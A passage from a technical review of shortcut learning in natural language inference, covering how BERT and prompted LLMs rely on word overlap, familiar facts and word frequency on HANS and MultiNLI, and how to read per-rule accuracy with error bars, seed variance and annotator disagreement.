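About 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the training set, made a very large difference to the overlap items, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Pairs whose words the researchers had simply shuffled, with random labels, had no such effect. (The starting figures are averages over 100 training runs, which is why BERT scores 19% on swapped sentences here and scored 0% in the original study.)

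The improvement on relative clauses, which were absent from the added pairs, supports the idea that BERT had already learned some of the relevant grammar. However, accuracy on entailed overlap items fell from 96% to 77%. With the largest addition, BERT predicted "entailment" for 87% of the passive items whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but for only 67% of those whose hypothesis does.

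Min and colleagues think BERT may represent passives poorly. A cruder explanation is that BERT learned to treat a change in word order as a sign of non-entailment, because every added pair changes the word order. This rule would give the wrong answers for passives. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", although the main words are in the same order. "The authors were supported by the tourists" does entail "The tourists supported the authors", although the order is reversed. The rule also fits the rest of the table, since the overlap templates that improved all change the word order, while subsequence and constituent items never do.

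But BERT must have been using more than word order. "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete", which also changes the order. BERT still labeled 76% of these pairs "entailment", compared with 17% of the relative-clause pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

### Does the problem lie in the data or the model?

Later models did better on HANS without any added pairs. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on MultiNLI, and it scored 49.9% on HANS. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

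Pretraining might have taught these models to ignore the shortcut or helped them learn from MultiNLI's few counterexamples. To find out, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest overlap. Once enough were gone, most of the pretrained models scored little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not hurt their scores, so the models had evidently relied on the counterexamples.

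Tu and colleagues counted 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. In 85% of the 727, the hypothesis isn't an unbroken string from the premise, which explains why the gains on HANS were largest on the overlap items. Rare examples also take longer to learn, which explains why BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the training data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth.

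The model still matters, because some models learn much more than others from the same counterexamples. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained models of many sizes on MultiNLI:

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67% | 50% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 87% | 78% |
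| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90% | 82% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84% | 69% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy rose by 13 points on MultiNLI but barely changed on HANS. A small model can still do well. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, matched BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters.

BERT models that encoded the premise and hypothesis separately scored only 51% to 53% on HANS, although this design might seem a good way to stop a model from matching words. Training details mattered as much as some of these design choices. Bhargava and colleagues got 54% from BERT-base with a standard training program and 69% with their own. Chance also plays a part, since *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) and *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) both found that models trained on the same data can differ widely in how much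 they rely on overlap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies still find the shortcut in BERT. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT-base on MultiNLI ten times. On average, the model scored 84% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS, and it labeled 94.7% of the HANS items "entailment". These figures imply that it gave that label to about 97% of the entailed items and 93% of the others.

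They also gave BERT a graph of each sentence's meaning, which shows who did what to whom. With the graphs written out as text beside the sentences, HANS accuracy fell to 47%, and BERT now answered "non-entailment" for about 87% of the items. If BERT's only problem had been identifying subjects and objects, the graphs should have helped a great deal. They supplied that information, but training on MultiNLI still did little to make BERT use it properly.

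Changing the training procedure has been more successful. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict a label, written as short programs. They kept the patterns that did, then rewrote sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the label and checked whether a trained model's answers changed. They then used the confirmed patterns, several of which were forms of word overlap, in product-of-experts training. The limited model in this version can detect words that the two sentences share.

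This raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed overlap items from 9.5% to 54.3%. The runs varied widely, however, with a standard deviation of 19 points across only three of them. An older method, from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), gives more weight to difficult training items, and its reported results are higher:

| Model and training | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | Entailed |
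|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 10% | 1% | 5% | 99% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 54% | 15% | 29% | 95% |
| BERT-base, more weight on difficult items | 82% | 41% | 61% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 81% | 30% | 41% | 98% |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 88% | 36% | 52% | 97% |

Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracy above 97% on entailed items for all but one of their methods, but their overall scores imply only about 95% for BERT-base with product of experts. The table's other entailed figures for their models are also derived from overall scores. The older method's higher scores also came with a larger drop in accuracy on entailed items. RoBERTa-base without any special training outperformed BERT-base with product of experts, so the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the remedy. Subsequence items remain the hardest in every row, and MultiNLI has very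 few counterexamples of that kind.

Much larger models can also learn the shortcut. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion on a small part of MultiNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MultiNLI and 99% on the entailed HANS items, but only 39% and 45% on the non-entailed ones. A training method that rewards the correct answer when the prompt states a sound principle and discourages it when the prompt states a misleading one raised the non-entailed scores to 48% and 50%.

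RoBERTa-base averages about 50% on the same non-entailed items after ordinary training, although it is more than fifty times smaller. The amount of training data is a likely reason. Counterexamples are already rare in MultiNLI, and a small sample contains only a few, so even a capable model gets little training evidence that a hypothesis can share the premise's words without being entailed.

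## Do models never trained on these datasets take the same shortcuts?

BERT learned to trust shared words because MultiNLI hypotheses made from the premise's words are nearly always entailments. Nobody has fine-tuned a prompted model on MultiNLI or SNLI for the test, so if it makes similar errors, the cause must lie elsewhere:

- **Pretraining:** ordinary text teaches a model many facts, and which words are common, and either could influence its answers.
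- **Instruction tuning:** this further training on following instructions may include NLI examples, along with their artifacts.
- **The prompt:** its wording or worked examples can push a model towards one answer.
- **Exposure to the benchmark:** the training data may include copies of the test.

The source of a shortcut matters because balancing a dataset can remove that dataset's clues but not one the model learned from the web.

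### Familiar facts

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset that differ only in the verb phrase, such as "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". Half the pairs were entailments, and none of those entailments held in both directions. The prompts included four worked examples, because the models did poorly without them.

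"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" tests the suspicion that a model tends to answer "entailment" when it would already label the hypothesis true, whatever the premise. The researchers asked each model separately whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement premise "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't.

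With these random premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it considered true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Neither of those two had been instruction-tuned, which suggests that pretraining is the cause. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises entailed their hypotheses, so some of the "entailment" answers were correct, but probably too few to explain the difference.

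Instructing GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The two rates fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

The familiar-fact bias has an effect like that of a hypothesis-only clue, since the model judges the hypothesis and neglects the premise. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the bias to pretraining and hypothesis-only clues to artifacts in labeled training data. A word-counting classifier like fastText would probably miss the familiar-fact bias.

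### Replacing the names

McKenna and colleagues also replaced the people, places and things in both sentences, producing pairs such as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" and "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". The inference depends on the verb phrase, so the label stays the same. The table shows how often each model answered "entailment" when the hypothesis followed and when it didn't. (The second figure in each cell is derived from the reported precision and recall.)

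| Names in the pair | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% / 34% | 92% / 56% | 76% / 28% |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 67% / 30% | 76% / 41% | 51% / 13% |
| Rare real names | 64% / 36% | 67% / 35% | 59% / 26% |
| Common real names | 54% / 26% | 55% / 25% | 52% / 22% |

McKenna and colleagues stress that the models recognized far fewer entailments after the change, and conclude that names help a model retrieve memorized facts. However, the models also wrongly answered "entailment" less often. With common names, overall accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA and by about 8 for PaLM. For GPT-3.5 especially, the names seem to have affected how often it answered "entailment" much more than how well it distinguished entailments from non-entailments.

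Common names lowered recognition of entailments more than rare names did. One possible reason is that training data contains more information about places like Helsinki, which could make a model less likely to label "Helsinki exports apples" as entailed even when the premise supports it.

### Common words

General words tend to be more common than specific ones. "Talk" is more common than "whisper", and whispering to someone entails talking to them. A model could therefore often be right by answering "entailment" whenever the verb phrase in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise.

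To isolate this habit, McKenna and colleagues combined random premises with placeholders, which made it unlikely that a real entailment or a remembered fact explained the answer. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had a more common verb phrase than the premise.

They then compared ordinary Levy/Holt pairs on which each bias gives the right answer with pairs on which it gives the wrong one. A score of 0 here means random guessing and 100 is perfect:

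| Model | Familiar fact: right | Familiar fact: wrong | Common words: right | Common words: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

The familiar-fact columns probably overstate the effect of memory. With placeholders instead of names, GPT-3.5 labeled only two of the hypotheses true, yet it still scored 67.1 on the first group and 18.8 on the second. Recalled facts can't explain that gap, so the second group must also be harder for other reasons. The results with random premises are better evidence because the correct answer in that test is nearly always the same. The effect also varies by dataset. On pairs from the first RTE challenge, PaLM scored 87.1 when the familiar-fact bias favored the correct answer and 83.4 when it favored the wrong one.

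These models are now several generations old, but GPT-4 showed the same trends in a smaller test. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* also found the common-word bias in models from 2023 to 2025. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 84.3 out of 100 when the more common verb phrase pointed to the right answer and 70.6 when it pointed to the wrong one.

Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs where the bias gave the right answer, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 where it gave the wrong one. The study concludes that fine-tuning weakens reasoning in the less common direction, but scores on those pairs changed by less than three points for all four models. The training seems mostly to have failed to improve those scores rather than lowered them.

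### An early large model on HANS

Neither of these biases concerns the words that the two sentences share. HANS, the template-based test of that shortcut, gave an early surprise with Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2022. Its developers put 32 solved HANS examples in each prompt, all from templates other than the one they were testing. They also corrected for the model's general preference for one answer. The table compares how often it answered "entailment" with the figures for BERT after training on MultiNLI:

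| Construction | BERT: follows | BERT: doesn't follow | Megatron-Turing: follows | Megatron-Turing: doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 100% | 100% | 75% | 5% |
| Conjunction | 77% | 61% | 46% | 1% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 100% | 75% | 70% | 2% |
| Clause after "remembered", "said" and similar verbs | 99% | 78% | 82% | 21% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" and similar words | 100% | 50% | 79% | 19% |

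Megatron-Turing was better than BERT at telling pairs where the hypothesis follows from pairs where it doesn't on every construction, though only slightly better for clauses after "because", "unless" and similar words. It also rejected 97.5% of the pairs with subject and object swapped, while BERT had accepted them all. Its score was low on conjunction pairs where the hypothesis does follow, even though people find sentences like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" easy. It almost never accepted a conjunction pair where the hypothesis doesn't follow, so it was rejecting these pairs too readily.

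The model did worst when the hypothesis was an unbroken string of words from the premise. It was right on only 26% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which can briefly mislead human readers too.

These scores measure what the model could distinguish with help. With two examples and no correction, it got about 70% of HANS items right, and its developers found that it relied partly on shared words by default. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did much better than chance, no matter how many examples it received.

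### Eight models and six shortcuts

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave eight models HANS items for each of its three shortcuts, along with 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. They also altered the MultiNLI pairs in three ways that should leave the label alone: adding a negated clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeating a phrase such as "red is red" five times, and rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible. These are results for six of the models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

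| Model | MultiNLI | HANS: entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | Negated clause | Repeated phrase | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 96% | 100% | 74% | 80% | 54% | 67% | 70% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 83% | 98% | 49% | 47% | 53% | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 65% | 84% | 58% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 58% | 69% | 41% | 54% | 35% | 52% | 54% | 53% |
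| Llama 2, 13 billion | 54% | 98% | 42% | 6% | 1% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 49% | 54% | 96% | 74% | 76% | 38% | 41% | 43% |

Like BERT, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "entailment" for almost every subsequence and constituent item. GPT-4 mostly avoided the shortcuts, and Mistral made the opposite mistake, rejecting nearly half of the true entailments. So prompted models don't all share one bias, but most of them, like fine-tuned models, did worse on subsequence and constituent items than on overlap items.

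The added negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points and made GPT-4 answer "contradiction" more often, which fits the negation shortcut. But repeating "red is red", which contains no negation, lowered its accuracy by 18 points, so odd wording probably caused part of the 31-point drop. Some of the labels are also debatable, because one of the six added clauses, "and history never change", isn't obviously true.

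Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The Llama 2 results in the table don't clearly show this, since the largest model did much better than the middle one on two of the three shortcuts. The Llama 3 results support the claim better. The 8-billion-parameter model got 40% of the non-entailed constituent items right, while the 70-billion-parameter model got only 11%.

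Worked examples could lower accuracy. With three ordinary MultiNLI pairs in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed constituent items fell from 40% to 9%, and the largest Llama 2's fell from 35% to 2%. Three pairs are hardly enough to teach a model that shared words signal entailment, so they probably only changed which answers the models tended to give.

Examples taken from the shortcut tests themselves worked better. With them, GPT-3.5 averaged 72% on HANS across both labels, compared with 63% with no examples. Yuan and colleagues consider these examples still worse than none, but that is true only of some non-entailed items.

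### What step-by-step prompting changed

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to write out their analysis before answering. They conclude that this notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, citing gains on non-entailed constituent items of 14 points for GPT-4 and 41 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The entailed items tell a different story for Llama. (The averages for all HANS items are derived from the scores for each label.)

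| Model | All HANS: direct | All HANS: step by step | Entailed constituent: direct | Entailed constituent: step by step | Not entailed constituent: direct | Not entailed constituent: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% | 74.9% | 47.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.0% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 78.7% | 40.2% | 35.3% |
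| Llama 2, 70 billion | 56.0% | 59.3% | 77.8% | 72.0% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 57.3% | 56.5% | 95.9% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 41.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.8% | 74.7% | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

The smaller Llama's 41-point gain came with a 42-point loss on the entailed items because the model answered "entailment" less often. Its answers still had no useful connection to the correct label. GPT-4's gain was real, because it kept nearly all of its accuracy on entailed items, but its accuracy on non-entailed *subsequence* items fell from 73.5% to 61.3%, leaving its HANS average almost unchanged. Mistral had the clearest overall improvement, at about 7 points.

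Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help a model when the reasoning itself uses the shortcut. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that the two statements were "syntactically identical" and answered "entailment".

### Which benchmarks still separate models?

*Lost in Inference* tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models, none of them instruction-tuned. The five benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the hardest round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which a model chooses the more plausible explanation for two events.

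Except on αNLI, the models needed at least one example in the prompt to do well, and the gains from adding more mostly levelled off after three or four. With examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the benchmarks but never exceeded 70% on ANLI. Scores on HANS, SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI separated small models from large ones, but on αNLI the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched the 405-billion one, at about 85%.

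The remaining errors on MultiNLI were often debatable. The researchers examined 40 wrong answers from the largest Llama model and found some ambiguity in every one. For example, one premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". The official label is contradiction, but Llama answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people.

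Those 100 judgments come from ChaosNLI, which collected extra labels for part of SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI. Replacing the official label with the most common one changed 32% of the labels in the MultiNLI part and raised the largest Llama's accuracy there from 64.0% to 69.7%. Larger models' probabilities also came closer to the distribution of human labels, but the remaining difference was still larger than the difference between two groups of people.

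This suggests that shortcuts weren't the main cause of the largest Llama's errors on MultiNLI. The model may still have used them, since a shortcut usually gives the right answer on MultiNLI and so causes few errors.

### Had the models already seen the tests?

A model may also do well because its training data included the benchmark. *Lost in Inference* trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to check for this contamination. It flagged test items that shared strings of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with the training data. These included large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, probably because those datasets take their premises from public text, but almost no HANS items. Removing the flagged items had almost no effect on the scores.

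This is reassuring about the larger of those two models. The smaller one is a weak test because it never rose above chance on HANS, SNLI or MultiNLI, so it had no inflated score to detect. The check also doesn't cover models trained on other data. Vrabcová and colleagues noticed that Qwen did unusually well on SNLI's original English sentences, and contamination remains a possible explanation. String matching would also miss a paraphrased copy of a test item.

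### The gap in evidence on current models

A search of recent preprints found no HANS, SNLI or MultiNLI scores for prompted models released in 2026, including reasoning models. The 2026 HANS scores from Ravuru and Srivastava are for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that prompted models remain well below people on general inference, but the prompted models it relies on are Llama 2 and Mistral, the better of which had an F1 score of 51.8%. GPT-4's results had already shown that those two were a poor guide to what prompted models could do.

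The most closely related recent evidence comes from other tasks. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on sentences with nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, the median performance gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. A model that followed the grammar alone would do equally well on both, so these models were apparently also guessing from what usually happens, which resembles the familiar-fact bias. Yoon and colleagues found that 2026 models often repeat their original answer when a question is negated, which may be related.

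Old shortcuts can still work on new benchmarks. On *SEA-NLI*, a rule that uses only the number of words the sentences share, and predicts "entailment" for the highest overlap and "neutral" for the lowest, has an F1 score of 54.1%. On the dataset's hard version, its score falls to 39.7%, not far above guessing. A current model's result on the hard version would therefore be more informative, especially alongside its HANS results for each label.

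## How should accuracy broken down by rule be read?

Breaking a model's accuracy down by hypothesis-generation rule can locate weaknesses that are hidden in an overall score. But accuracy on each rule also depends on which labels the rule produces, how many items there are and how varied they are, which training run the researchers tested, and whether people agree on the answers.

### Would a constant answer do as well?

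Of the 8,193 pairs in Glockner's word-swap test, 7,164 are contradictions. A program that answered "contradiction" every time, without reading either sentence, would therefore score

7,164 / 8,193 = 87.4%

That is higher than the score of every system in the original paper, including the WordNet lookup program's 85.8%. Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that this skew makes the set unsuitable for training or for use as a main test of NLI.

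Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. ESIM's 65.6% is far below the score for always answering "contradiction", so ESIM can't simply have preferred that label. BERT's later 94.3% means about 470 errors. Always answering "contradiction" requires no knowledge and makes 1,029 errors, so BERT reduced that number by only a little over half.

One remedy is to average the accuracies for the three labels. A model that always gives the same label then scores 33.3%, the average of 100%, 0% and 0%. But only 47 of the pairs are neutral, and they would determine a third of the score.

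Breaking accuracy down by rule can make it harder to interpret, because many rules produce only one label, and accuracy on those rules can't distinguish skill from a preference for that label. The solution is to make the same kind of edit lead to different labels. For example, changing "a red ball" to "a blue ball" gives a contradiction, changing "a scarlet ball" to "a red ball" gives an entailment, and changing "a red ball" to "a scarlet ball" gives a neutral pair. A model that merely prefers "contradiction" will get the last two wrong.

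### How large is the margin of error?

Decomposable Attention labeled 19 of the 60 planet swaps correctly, or 31.7%. If those 60 are a random sample of possible planet swaps, another sample would probably give a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% margin for an accuracy p measured on n independent items:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here it is 1.96 × √(0.317 × 0.683 / 60), or about 12 points either way.

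The formula fails when a score is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. The two methods give these results for the planets:

| System | Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet lookup program | 60 of 60 | 100.0% to 100.0% | 94.0% to 100.0% |
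| Decomposable Attention | 19 of 60 | 19.9% to 43.4% | 21.3% to 44.2% |
| KIM | 3 of 60 | −0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |

The usual formula implies that the lookup program could never make a mistake, and that KIM's true accuracy might be negative. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

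Breakdowns often have much smaller rows than this. In NaN-NLI, RoBERTa made no errors on the four uses of a changed sentence structure. The Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 49%, so it could still fail on nearly half of such edits. More rows also make it more likely that an interval will miss the true value. In a table with 14 independent rows, there is about an even chance that at least one 95% interval does.

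Comparing two models requires more than their two scores. Residual-Stacked-Encoder got 13 of the planet swaps right, which put it 10 percentage points below Decomposable Attention. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that gap is about 16 points, so the gap is no evidence of a difference. Miller advises comparing the models item by item instead. If Decomposable Attention got the same 13 items right plus six others, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, and the difference looks real. The published table doesn't show whether it did, so researchers should release each model's answer to every item.

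### A thousand fillings of one template

These formulas assume that items are independent, but items from the same template are not. A model that wrongly judges that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors" will probably make the same mistake on most other swaps from that template. If it treated all thousand items alike, they would provide only as much evidence as one item.

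Miller recommends a clustered standard error for items that come in related groups. It adds a term for how far items in the same group succeed or fail together:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the overall accuracy, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same group.

Treating each template as a cluster can greatly widen the margin of error on HANS. BERT's average accuracies on the five templates for non-entailed overlap items are 19%, 41%, 33%, 45% and 1%, or about 28% overall. If these were one model's scores on 5,000 independent items, the margin of error would be 1.2 points. With clustering by template, it is about 14 points, and five clusters are too few to make that estimate reliable. The wider margin is the relevant one for claims about word order in general, while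 the narrower one is reasonable for claims about these five templates only.

The adjustment is usually smaller outside template sets. Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The calculation is also getting easier. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for this kind of analysis and notes that the statistical methods are decades old.

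Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same dependence by training BERT ten times. They separated the variation in accuracy between runs that came from items changing independently from the variation that came from items changing together. On HANS, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, but it would have been 0.10 if the items had changed independently. On MultiNLI, the two figures were 0.24 and 0.18. The HANS items that changed together formed blocks that matched the templates.

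### Which training run?

A researcher who fine-tunes a model once gets one of many possible models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MultiNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On non-entailed HANS items, they varied enormously:

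| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap items | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Clause directly after "unless" and similar words | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |

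The original HANS study reported 0% accuracy for BERT on swapped sentences. That was accurate for one run, but another run could have scored 66%, and the MultiNLI scores would not have revealed the difference. The failure on passives is much more consistent, since no run got more than 4% of them right.

The mean can also mislead, because it may lie between groups of models that perform very differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that did relatively well on the overlap items and one that failed badly. Showing every run is better than showing only the average.

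A few runs may not be enough to establish even a large improvement. Ravuru and Srivastava's gain on non-entailed overlap items, from 9.5% to 54.3%, rests on three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points. A standard 95% interval for a mean of three runs is

54.3 ± 4.30 × 19 / √3, or about 54 ± 47 points

That interval barely includes the starting score. It is rough, because accuracies can't go below zero and three runs provide little information about how the results are distributed. The improvement may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

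Choosing the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training) doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored best on one part of HANS and tested it on the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

Prompted models don't need retraining for each test, but their answers can still vary when they sample words at random. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but even unlimited repetition would remove only two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

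### Do people agree on the answer?

An error means less when people disagree about the label. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one point. For 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster. When a pair needed more than one cluster, the extra clusters generally helped predict held-out ratings.

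People's ratings varied more when they saw more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 300 word swaps involving hypernyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms, the same relations that many editing rules use. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw only the two words, 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. Still, even when two words have an obvious relation, swapping one for the other in a sentence may not produce an obvious label.

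Some disagreement between annotators is error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 MultiNLI pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators had used all three labels, but those who chose "entailment" and "contradiction" later rejected their own explanations, which left only "neutral".

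In 37.6% of the pairs, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had chosen it. Even so, the average number of labels per pair only fell from 1.76 to 1.50. These pairs came from a collection with low agreement, so the figures would be lower for MultiNLI as a whole. Still, *Beyond correlation* (2024) reports that more than 40% of MultiNLI items had some disagreement among their five labels, and it recommends reporting results separately by level of agreement.

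The rule is a poor guide to which items people will dispute. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, analyzed 3,113 low-agreement pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, each with 100 labels. Negation, quantifiers such as "most" and monotonicity explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. In one heavily disputed pair, Choi's program found no word that reverses or blocks the usual inference from specific to general terms. The premise was that tourist offices "can be very helpful", and the hypothesis was "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Forty-nine people labeled the pair neutral, 26 contradiction and 25 entailment, so at least half would be marked wrong whatever the official label. Researchers therefore have to measure human accuracy for each rule rather than infer it from the grammar.

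### When a defensible "neutral" counts as an error

A model's answer can be reasonable even when it differs from a label that annotators strongly agree on. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, discuss an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose "contradiction", which is correct under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Without that convention, the sentences probably describe different cars on different roads, and "neutral" is the better answer.

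A prompted model whose instructions don't mention the convention could answer "neutral" to the race-car pair and be marked wrong. It could do the same on almost every item written with a rule that swaps countries or colors, and its low accuracy on that rule would then look like an inability to tell Mexico from Peru.

The convention can also cause the opposite error when a model applies it too widely. Chen and colleagues paired factual claims with retrieved Wikipedia sentences that were often about something else. Of 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral and only 66 were contradictions. A T5 model fine-tuned on SNLI found 94% of the contradictions, but only 8% of its "contradiction" answers were correct. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted with eight examples, found 59% of the contradictions, and its "contradiction" answers were correct 37% of the time. It recognized 90% of the neutral pairs, compared with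 T5's 22%. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, since the researchers chose pairs that another fine-tuned NLI model had labeled entailment or contradiction. Gemini answered "contradiction" more sparingly than T5, which helped it here but would lower its score on SNLI.

Researchers can test this explanation by running the same items with and without a sentence in the prompt stating that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. If most of the errors disappear when the sentence is included, the model interpreted the words correctly but didn't apply this convention. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label, as HANS does, also avoids the problem, though it hides any real confusion between the two.

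### Is the training data or the model at fault?

If a low score survives all these checks, the model may be unable to learn the inference, or its training data may never have required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to distinguish these explanations. They further train a model that was trained on an ordinary dataset, using a small number of items of the failing kind, then test it on new items of that kind and on the original test set.

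| Result | What it suggests | Case from the MultiNLI stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model improves on the failing items and keeps its original accuracy | The original training data lacked such items | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes much | The model has difficulty learning from such items | Misspelled words |
| Original accuracy falls | The new items reward habits that conflict with the original data | Numerical reasoning |

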